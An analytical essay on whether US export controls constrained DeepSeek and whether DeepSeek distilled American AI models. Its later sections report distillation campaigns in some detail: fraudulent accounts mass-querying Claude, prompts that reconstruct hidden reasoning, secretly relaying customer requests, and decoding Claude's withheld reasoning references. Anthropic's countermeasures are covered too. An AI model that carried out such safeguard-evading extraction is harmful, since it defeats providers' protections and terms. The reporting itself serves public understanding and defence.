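The 10,000 H100s matter most to the argument and have the weakest evidence behind them. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, but DeepSeek reported using H800s in its *Nature* supplement, and Nvidia called the company's advances "fully export control compliant". The black market was large enough to supply the H100s. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but its industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. In mid-2024 journalists at The Information, a technology news site, interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of sales worth more than $100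 million. At Amodei's rough price of $1 billion for 50,000 chips, 10,000 would cost about $200 million, so a couple of these networks could have supplied them, though nobody has published evidence that they did.

### How the H800 met the 2022 limits

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded its limits on both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia could comply by slowing a chip's links to other chips without reducing its processing power. The officials who wrote the rule had considered that a company might design a chip around the limits, but they assumed this would take several years, as a new chip usually does. According to CSIS, they did not know that Nvidia could alter chips after making them. Chipmakers build in tiny electrical fuses so that they can switch off a defective part and still sell the rest of the chip. Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s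 to slow their links. The H800 required some minor redesign.

The two chips were good enough that buyers had effectively no need for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could sell them. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the twelve months to the end of October 2023, though that figure includes chips with little use in AI.

Liang told a Chinese interviewer that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. CSIS attributes this penalty to using H800s instead of H100s. That interpretation fits poorly with V3's training, in which DeepSeek's H800s did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's H100s did in training Llama. Either DeepSeek had removed most of the penalty by late 2024, with 8-bit arithmetic and its scheduling program, or Liang was talking about more than the speed of the links between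 chips.

RAND argues that if the Commerce Department had corrected its mistake faster, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s and would have found it harder. Assuming that the H20s ran at the same share of their peak speed as the chips DeepSeek used, V3 would have needed 6.7 times as many chip-hours, or about 18.7 million. Training would have taken a little over a year on 2,048 chips, or two months on about 13,700. This would have been a real handicap, but a company with 30,000 H20s could have managed it.

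The A100s make the point more strongly. Nvidia rates the A100 at about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 35 percent of that, which is what DeepSeek got from its H800s measured against their 16-bit peak, 10,000 A100s would get through V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (10,000 × 0.35 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.0 million seconds

or about five weeks. High-Flyer also used these chips for trading, and an older cluster might have run less smoothly, so two or three months is a safer guess. Even so, a company could have trained V3 on hardware that was already in China before the United States had any such rule. Better rules could have made the experiments leading up to V3 slower and more expensive. They could not have put the final run out of reach.

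### The Blackwell allegation

American rules bar the shipment to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that followed the H100's. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of them. According to PhoneArena's summary of the story, *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025), buyers ordered 2,000 to 2,300 chips for "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China under false descriptions. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek reportedly denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C. The report was unverified at the time, as Alleyne (2025) noted in *Nvidia Calls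 DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*.

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing the model, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

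At least one trace of the hardware used in training seems to have survived. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study of the numbers inside released models. Before training, a program fills a model with pseudo-random values generated from a single number, the seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so chips with different numbers of cores put the same values in different places. An H800 has 132 cores, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training overwrites most of the starting values but leaves some unchanged, such as those for words that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged values.

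DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, and both matched Blackwell. For V4-Flash, DePue's team ran the process on a real Blackwell chip and exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers, while an H100 reproduced none. For V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the Blackwell chip failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account of the study. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it does not settle the older dispute about V3.

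This is much better evidence than an anonymous briefing, at least for V4-Flash. It identifies the chip that created the model's starting values, but a company could in principle then train the model on a different chip, although it is hard to see why DeepSeek would do so. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, adds that no outside group had fully repeated the hardware tests by mid-November and that the public code did not yet include the data for V4-Pro.

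The fingerprint also does not show where the chips were. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cites the hardware site Tom's Hardware, which said that, as far as it could tell, Chinese companies can legally rent Blackwells abroad. That summer, American officials feared that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms acquire the chips through overseas subsidiaries, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). DeepSeek very probably used Blackwells for V4, but it is still unknown whether it smuggled them to Inner Mongolia, bought them through a subsidiary or rented them in another country. Each route would point to a different weakness in the controls.

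The number of chips is modest in every account. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000. That is close to the number in the smuggling story, but the story named the B100 and B200, and V4-Pro matches a different Blackwell type.

### The case that the controls had failed

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, made a good case that the controls had failed. They were meant to slow China's progress in AI, but more than two years after the first of them, a Chinese company had produced models close to the best American ones. Brookings listed two known weaknesses, a robust black market in controlled chips and the ability of companies to use chips in other countries without possessing them. It considered a third weakness more fundamental, that scarcity had pushed Chinese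 engineers into methods their American counterparts had no need to look for. Once China can make its own leading chips, it will have the better methods as well.

The claim that export controls failed is largely right about the first year of the rules. Even CSIS, which wants to keep the controls, concludes that DeepSeek's success "in large part" reflects the flawed rules of October 2022. Critics and supporters of the controls disagree about whether corrected rules can do better.

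The claim about scarcity goes further, because it implies that even a perfect rule would backfire. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about leaks. Scarcity could have made Chinese companies inventive only if they couldn't get all the chips they wanted, in which case the controls were working at least to that extent. A partly leaky rule could have produced some scarcity and some invention, but accepting this weakens both claims.

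Brookings made its argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate. The figure for the final training run seems accurate, but DeepSeek's total stock of chips was hardly that of a poor company. RAND argues that if having less compute led to better innovation, small startups would lead the field rather than companies that had spent over $500 million on chips. CSIS adds that High-Flyer was obsessed with efficient computing before the United States imposed any restrictions.

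The individual techniques are better evidence than these general points. DeepSeek's limits on how far data travels between servers, and its program for hiding the delays, clearly respond to the slow links of the H800. They mostly recovered performance lost to the export rules, which a company with faster links would have had without the extra work. The largest saving in V3 came from its mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the arithmetic on any chip and would have been attractive to DeepSeek even without export controls.

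Meta is the best evidence for the Brookings argument that an abundance of chips encourages carelessness. It had far more chips than DeepSeek and, with Llama, used them far less efficiently. But Anthropic also had plenty of chips, and if Amodei's cost figures are right, it was about as efficient as the trend would predict. This suggests that an American laboratory could become efficient without a shortage, even if abundance made Meta careless.

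*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) later provided broader evidence from research papers and activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to other work, towards ways of using less compute, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with little training. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers also made 0.143 more copies of each language-model project per week for their own use, compared with 0.012 more for American developers.

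The study describes this as an association, and it could have other causes. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule and gave developers everywhere new reasons to work on language models. Copying a project on GitHub also takes one click, so it may not reflect much work. The shift in research fits the scarcity argument better, but it is mainly a shift towards running and adapting existing models, so it gives less support to the claim that shortage helped China train leading ones. *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, concedes that there is some truth in the saying that necessity is the mother of invention, but observes that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up over 90 percent of their computing resources to become more inventive.

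The main problem with the claim that export controls backfired is that scarcity can push engineers to focus on efficiency and still leave them worse off, because they run fewer experiments. The controls accelerated China's progress only if the efficiency gains outweighed the lost experiments, and neither R1 nor the GitHub data comes close to showing that they did.

### The case that they were needed

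Supporters of the controls made three arguments in the weeks after R1, and they are not equally good.

One argument was that DeepSeek's chips came through gaps that the government had closed or could close. This is true of the H800s and of any smuggled H100s. RAND lists other gaps that had more to do with China's chip supply in general. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of controlled chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for Huawei. A plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory was reported in July 2024 but took effect only in December, which gave Chinese buyers five months to stockpile. RAND presents these gaps as reasons for quicker and smarter rules, but they could equally be reasons to doubt that the rules will ever be quick enough. The Commerce Department took about a year to correct the H800 mistake after noticing it, then took months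 to restrict memory, and neither delay had much to do with the technology. FAI complained that the bureau responsible was enforcing the rules "from the barrel of a giant spreadsheet".

The argument from delay is stronger. FAI dates the full effect of the controls to October 2023, only fifteen months before R1. The rule from that month set a ceiling at roughly the level of the H100. A fixed ceiling does little harm on the first day, because companies still have their old chips and the best new ones are not much better. It does more harm every year, as the chips above the ceiling improve and the stockpile ages. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's top data-centre chips doubled about every 1.43 years. If the ceiling stays where it is, the gap after *t* years is therefore

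gap = 2^(t / 1.43)

which gives 1.8 after fifteen months, 4.3 after three years and 11 after five. The same study put the actual gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6-fold, before a later change of policy that would shrink it to 3.54-fold. These are gaps per chip. A company can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them and paying for the electricity, as FAI admits, so the gap in total computing power may be smaller. But the direction is clear, and on this argument January 2025 was simply too early to judge.

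The last argument was that efficiency makes each chip worth more. FAI imagines Henry Ford finding a way to drive ten times as far on the same amount of petrol, and says that oil reserves would then become more valuable. Suppose the United States has ten chips for every one in China, and a published method doubles the output of each chip. US output rises from ten units to twenty, and China's from one to two. The absolute gap doubles, which supports FAI, but the ratio stays at ten to one. If the concern is a particular capability that needs two units of output, China can now reach it.

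Some early evidence suggested that cheaper models raised demand for chips. CSIS reports that the rental price of H100s on Amazon's cloud rose after R1, as customers started running DeepSeek's models. It also cites plans by Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon to spend nearly 50 percent more in 2025, but companies don't draw up plans of that size in a few weeks, so the rental price is better evidence.

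CSIS makes a separate argument that R1 doesn't affect. Nvidia could sell every chip its manufacturer could produce, so each chip it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one. The controls would then have helped American companies even if they had not slowed DeepSeek at all. This argument holds only while chips are scarce worldwide.

### Liang's statement

In July 2024, six months before R1's release, an interviewer asked Liang Wenfeng about raising money. He replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Supporters of the controls have widely quoted him since, with good reason, because he spoke before Washington had started arguing about his company and contradicted the story Chinese state media would later tell, that DeepSeek had broken through the American restrictions.

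A founder has ordinary reasons to complain about supplies, and Liang did not say what he would have done with more chips. His statement shows that he felt short of chips for his plans, but the shortage did not prevent the release of V3 less than six months later.

It also contradicts Amodei, one of the controls' best-known defenders, who wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies to show that the controls had not caused its inventiveness. If he is right, the controls had barely constrained DeepSeek by January 2025, and his other claim, that they were "actually working and adapting", depends heavily on their later effects. He based that claim on the mix of chips DeepSeek held, reasoning that without controls they would all have been H100s. The mix does show that the rules affected what DeepSeek bought. But by the conversion above, H100s,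 which the rules supposedly kept out, supplied over a third of its training power.

Liang and Amodei can both be partly right if DeepSeek had enough chips to train V3 but too few for what came next. This fits what happened after R1, when millions of people downloaded the app, the service suffered widespread outages, and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of computing capacity is far more likely. Any company would struggle with such a sudden rush, so the outages are only modest evidence that the controls caused a shortage.

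### Can any result refute the necessity reading?

Supporters of the controls asked for tighter ones when DeepSeek succeeded, but they would have taken the credit if it had failed. They also used the Blackwell allegation to support their case. Saif Khan, who had worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House, told Reuters that the reliance on smuggled Blackwells "underscores their massive shortfall" of Chinese chips. In a longer version of the story, Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, his former colleague Chris McGuire said it showed how dangerous it was to export any AI chips to China. Someone who thought the controls had failed could use the same news to argue that they had not kept a barred chip from a closely watched company.

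The failure reading can be just as slippery. If DeepSeek had few chips, the controls backfired, and if it had many, the controls leaked.

Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, offers a more respectable defense of the controls. He argues that they were always unlikely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular score, because a reasoning method is knowledge and, in his words, "discovery can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". On his account, the controls deny China the computing power to serve AI to millions or billions of people, which is where he thinks the economic and military benefits come from. This argument is coherent and may well be the best justification for the policy, but it means that R1 did not test the policy. Ball should then expect shortages of computing power for everyday use of Chinese AI, and his account is wrong if those never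 appear.

Amodei's version includes numbers, so it can also be proved wrong. He thinks the controls were meant to stop China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful AI to require in 2026 or 2027, not to stop it from getting a few tens of thousands. He argues that a billion dollars of trade can stay hidden, but that ten billion is hard to hide and a hundred billion harder. He is wrong about what controls can do if Chinese companies have millions of leading chips by the end of 2027, and wrong about the need for that many chips if those companies match the American leaders without them.

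His argument about hiding covers only smuggling, and a legal data centre doesn't need to be hidden. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that workers were installing about 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. This is far short of a million chips, but it is one company in one country, and counting only the chips that cross the Chinese border would be a mistake.

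Amodei's claim is also hard to disprove, because it covers only "well-enforced" controls. If China gets millions of chips anyway, a supporter can always blame poor enforcement. But enforcement is part of the policy. If the rules would work only with staff and money that Congress never provides, that counts against them.

### How far R1 should have moved anyone

An example with made-up numbers helps show how much a single release can prove. Suppose someone in early January 2025 thought two claims were equally likely. The first is that controls do not bind, meaning that Chinese developers can do roughly what they would have done without them. The second is that controls bind late, meaning that they do little at first and hurt more each year.

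How probable was R1 under each? If controls do not bind, a strong Chinese reasoning model by early 2025 was quite likely, say 0.8. If controls bind late, it was somewhat less likely, say 0.6. It cannot have been much less likely, because a company could have trained V3 on the A100s it already owned and then needed only a few percent more compute for R1. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one claim than under its rival, is 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. The rule for updating is

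new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

so even odds become 1.33 to 1, or a probability of 57 percent that controls do not bind. The most discussed AI release since ChatGPT should have moved this person by seven points.

Now suppose the same person comes across credible testimony that a leading Chinese developer is short of chips. Such testimony is unlikely if controls do not bind, say 0.2, and a good deal more likely if they bind late, say 0.6. The ratio is one third:

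1.33 × (0.2 / 0.6) = 0.44

and the probability that controls do not bind falls to 31 percent. One believable sentence from the right person outweighs the release of the model, since it is the kind of thing one would hear in one case and seldom in the other.

Liang's statement is the obvious candidate, but its effect depends on how credible the reader finds it. A sceptic might say that founders complain about supplies whatever happens, and put the probabilities at 0.5 and 0.6. The result is then 53 percent, so the statement makes little difference. The effect of R1 also depends on the probabilities a person assigns. Someone who had been certain that controls would have an immediate effect might have given R1 a probability of 0.1, and ought to have changed their mind completely. That belief is a third claim, and few of the people defending the controls in January 2025 still held it, though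 some may have held it in 2022.

### Observations that would separate the two readings

Whatever observation is to settle the dispute has to be likely under one claim and unlikely under the other. These are the best candidates.

| Observation | If controls do not bind | If controls bind late |
|---|---|---|
| Price of barred chips inside China | Close to the price elsewhere | Much higher, and the difference grows |
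| Largest Chinese training run compared with the largest American one | Ratio stays about the same | Chinese runs fall further behind |
| Service to users | Chinese companies meet demand | They cap use, close sign-ups or raise prices |
| A restricted chip becomes legal to buy | Few orders | Large orders at once |
| Date at which Chinese developers adopt a new chip generation | About when American ones do | Later, or only a few manage it |

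Price is probably the best of these, because the existence of smuggling fits both claims. Hardly anybody smuggled chips while the H800 was legal, but after the 2023 correction smuggling grew enough to attract prosecutors. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) recounts Operation Gatekeeper, announced by the Justice Department on 8 December 2025, which exposed a smuggling ring inside the United States. By PhoneArena's account, the ring had moved more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. People don't take such risks for chips they can easily buy, so the trade suggests that the rules were keeping some buyers short, but it also shows that chips were getting through. Price would help show how much the rules restrict supply, since they bind if a smuggled chip costs twice the normal price and hardly bind if it costs only five percent more.

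A lack of orders for a newly legal chip would not necessarily mean that Chinese companies don't need it, because Beijing may tell them not to buy it in order to protect Chinese manufacturers.

Some evidence already bears on the last row. Among the newest models that Unemployment Labs could read in November 2026, those from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had moved to Blackwell, none of them before April 2026. Blackwell chips had begun to reach American data centres around the time of R1. This split, with several large and wealthy companies still on the older generation, is more likely if controls bind late. It would also be expected if the companies that switched had found a way to get access to Blackwell that the others would soon use. Ant Group released a Hopper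 model in August 2026 and a Blackwell one in October.

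## Did DeepSeek copy American models?

DeepSeek may have broken rules on the use of American models as well as American chips. Nine days after R1's release, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, part of DeepSeek's apparent savings came from work that OpenAI had already paid for.

### What distillation is

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger. In the simplest form, a developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, throws out the poor answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token, as with any other text. The teacher can also invent practice problems or grade the student's attempts, and the student may then learn a lot without ever training on a sentence the teacher wrote.

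AI companies routinely distill their own models to get smaller ones that cost less to run. DeepSeek did this when it trained six small models on R1's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that one of them, built on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 72.6 percent on the AIME 2024 math exam. The same Alibaba model scored 47.0 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. For a small model, good worked examples work better than extensive trial and error, which gives a developer a reason to want a stronger rival's answers.

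OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carried a Reuters investigation from November 2026. Without such terms, a competitor could get the results of years of research for the price of the queries. Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, but distillation itself is not illegal. At least one American company has also distilled another's models. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

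People who said DeepSeek had copied American models often failed to distinguish between deliberate querying, contaminated web data and rediscovery. Deliberate querying means sending a rival's model many prompts and training on the answers. It breaks the provider's terms and leaves traces in the provider's logs.

A developer can train a model on another chatbot's output without meaning to. People have posted enormous amounts of chatbot output online since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and any company that trains on the web picks some of it up. Soon after V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Many took this as proof of copying, but a model trained on enough web pages quoting ChatGPT might do the same.

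Rediscovery means learning that something works and then finding one's own way to do it. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. It left out the details, but the announcement was still a strong hint that the method worked. On 28 January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had "independently found" some of the core ideas behind o1. The next day OpenAI raised the possibility that DeepSeek had used distillation. The two statements are compatible, because a company can work out a method for itself and still train on the outputs of another company's model.

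### The evidence about V3 and R1

In January 2025 OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated. Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly noticed, in autumn 2024, people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI said only that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, was less careful and spoke of "substantial evidence", but neither he nor OpenAI published any. Within days of these statements, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), written at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, noted that no further analysis or confirmation had followed.

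In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee's most specific evidence came from OpenAI, which said DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and had also used those models to grade answers and to filter and rework training data. This statement was much more precise than anything OpenAI had said in January, but OpenAI is a direct competitor of DeepSeek, and no court had ruled on whether the conduct was unlawful.

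DeepSeek answered in September 2025, in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper and its peer review. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. In the supplement, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. It conceded that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose. These denials are narrower than the accusation because they do not cover using OpenAI's models to grade or filter.

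The dates narrow the possibilities a little. DeepSeek gave July 2024 as the cutoff for V3's base data, and OpenAI released o1-preview that September. Web pages in that data could therefore have contained answers from GPT-4 and related models, but not o1's reasoning. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users. If any of it ended up in R1, someone at DeepSeek must have made an effort to get it, which is what OpenAI alleged.

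The answer for V3 depends largely on the same question. V3 learned from an internal version of R1, so any material taken from o1 to build R1 could also have reached V3, even though V3 was released first.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named six Chinese companies and alleged that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and that distillation was a common, neutral technique that American companies also used, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the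 state-owned Global Times. The ministry would hardly need to defend distillation if the allegations were clearly groundless.

The advisory deserves more weight than OpenAI's statement alone, since intelligence agencies may know things that OpenAI does not. But they may also have relied heavily on what the American companies told them.

The agencies also objected to the $5.6 million figure for V3 because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The fees for that data were probably small. The agencies put the total taken by all six companies at billions of tokens. If DeepSeek alone had bought ten billion at o1's list price of $60 per million output tokens, it would have paid $600,000, about a tenth of the cost of V3's final run. The agencies' point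 makes more sense if the "true cost" includes what OpenAI spent on building the model that produced the data. But a figure that included this spending would no longer be a training cost, and DeepSeek had already said that its $5.6 million excluded research.

More likely than not, people at DeepSeek queried OpenAI's models while developing R1. OpenAI's account is specific, Microsoft reportedly saw something similar, and the practice carried little stigma among Chinese researchers at the time. In November 2024, the month of R1's preview, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described training an Alibaba model on about 5,000 selected answers from o1, as NDTV recounts. The public evidence does not show how much DeepSeek took or what difference it made.

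### The campaigns of 2026

The evidence about later models is far more detailed. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the Select Committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. According to TechInformed, the memo described new methods of evading detection and the use of third-party services to hide where accounts came from. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same day, the administration official who told Reuters about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips also said DeepSeek's next model had probably been distilled from American ones.

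Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, gave new counts and named more companies.

| Company | Exchanges counted by February 2026 | Exchanges in the September 2026 report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
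| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1 percent of the February total, but the traffic Anthropic attributed to it was well targeted. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced it. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, making it the judge in another model's reinforcement training. A third group asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that Chinese censorship would allow. Anthropic said that shared payment methods and synchronised timing linked the accounts, and that it had traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It did not say when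 the exchanges took place, so nobody can tie them to a particular model.

According to Anthropic, by July 2026 DeepSeek was picking out customers who reached its models through programming tools such as Claude Code, secretly passing some of their requests to Claude and collecting the exchanges for training. Claude no longer returned its raw reasoning, only a coded reference that Anthropic's system could look up later. Anthropic says DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. Because DeepSeek was passing on customer requests, the 12.1 million exchanges probably include a lot of ordinary customer work, so they may overstate the increase since February in exchanges designed for training. DeepSeek could still train on all of them.

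Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data taken by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The cases it described involved Zhipu and Moonshot rather than DeepSeek, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Anthropic said it expected a permanent contest with distillers and had not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences. The safeguards may also have shifted distillation elsewhere. Later in October The Information reported, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* called the claim unverified and noted that no independent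 party had published server logs, account records or training data to support it. OpenAI had already accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Only Anthropic has seen the logs behind its numbers, and it competes with all these companies and campaigns for export controls. Its reports are still good evidence that DeepSeek was distilling Claude in 2026, because they attribute specific methods to specific organisations, which would be risky to invent. They are weaker evidence about 2024, because although DeepSeek may well have done the same then, it had stronger reasons to by 2026. By then American companies had moved on to models that carry out long programming tasks. A program can check each step of such a task less easily than it can check a mathematics answer, so another model's worked examples are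 more useful.

### Was copying necessary for R1?

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not copy American models, because it reached 77.9 percent on AIME 2024 without any worked examples of reasoning. Its training procedure does not require a teacher model, since the problems come with correct answers and a simple program grades the responses, so a developer could have followed it without ever seeing o1's reasoning.

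Unlike R1-Zero, R1 was trained on worked examples. By DeepSeek's account, these came mostly from its own models, but outsiders cannot check this, and the examples are the most obvious way American outputs could have entered the training. The two models' scores show how much R1's extra training stages could have mattered. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, 1.9 points more than R1-Zero, which is a little over half a problem out of thirty. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. So if DeepSeek did use American outputs in the extra stages, they may have helped make R1 readable and pleasant to use, but they can have added very little to the mathematical ability that alarmed Washington.

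One of two serious objections to this argument is that R1-Zero's base model was trained on web pages that included many chatbot answers, and may have absorbed patterns of reasoning that reinforcement learning merely brought out. DeepSeek addressed this in the *Nature* supplement with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After about 10,000 training steps, the model clearly outperformed both Alibaba's conventionally tuned version and GPT-4o. Its reasoning could not have come from o1, given the release dates. Older chatbots could still have influenced it, but that is true of nearly every model trained on recent web data, including American ones.

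The other objection is that all of this comes from DeepSeek. That is why reproductions by other groups matter. On 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published an attempt to recreate R1-Zero on a small scale. They took an Alibaba mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and trained it with reinforcement on only 8,000 problems, using no worked examples and no second network as a judge of the answers. Mercer and colleagues report the results:

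| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| MATH (high-school to competition problems) | 52.4 | 77.2 |

The model also began to write longer answers and to go back over its own work, as R1-Zero had. On AIME it solved ten problems instead of five, still far below R1-Zero's 77.9 percent. The Hong Kong team started with a model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, and it used an older reinforcement learning algorithm than DeepSeek's. Its result therefore confirms that the method works and that the exact recipe matters less than one might think, but not that the method alone would take a 671-billion-parameter model to the level of o1.

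Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, described its own version of reinforcement training and reported a score of 77.5 percent on AIME. The two companies could hardly have copied each other's finished models. Both could have copied o1, but the American agencies date Moonshot's distillation only to mid-2025 and later, according to Help Net Security. This looks much more like two teams working from the same public hint than like copying.

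Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the *Nature* paper, told the journal that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI material, but that other laboratories' results suggested the training method was good enough without it. That seems right. DeepSeek may have copied, but it probably did not need to copy to build a model that reasoned about as well as o1 in mathematics.

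### What distillation could explain

Distillation cannot explain why V3 took so few chip-hours. Training a model on GPT-4o's answers does not help a developer route tokens among experts or hide delays between chips, and the main training run needed the same number of operations wherever the text came from. If DeepSeek's account of the run is accurate, its engineers deserve credit for most of the reduction in chip-hours.

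Distillation could explain part of the quality DeepSeek got for its money. If distilled examples lifted V3's scores, they brought it closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet than its own compute and methods would have, and comparing the two models' costs makes DeepSeek's methods look more efficient than they were. A small amount of data can have this effect because the final stages of training use so little of it. DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand example conversations, and the Shanghai team built its whole training set of 10,750 examples from the answers it collected from o1. Even the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February count are a lot by comparison. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, though it has not published figures for the gain to any Chinese model.

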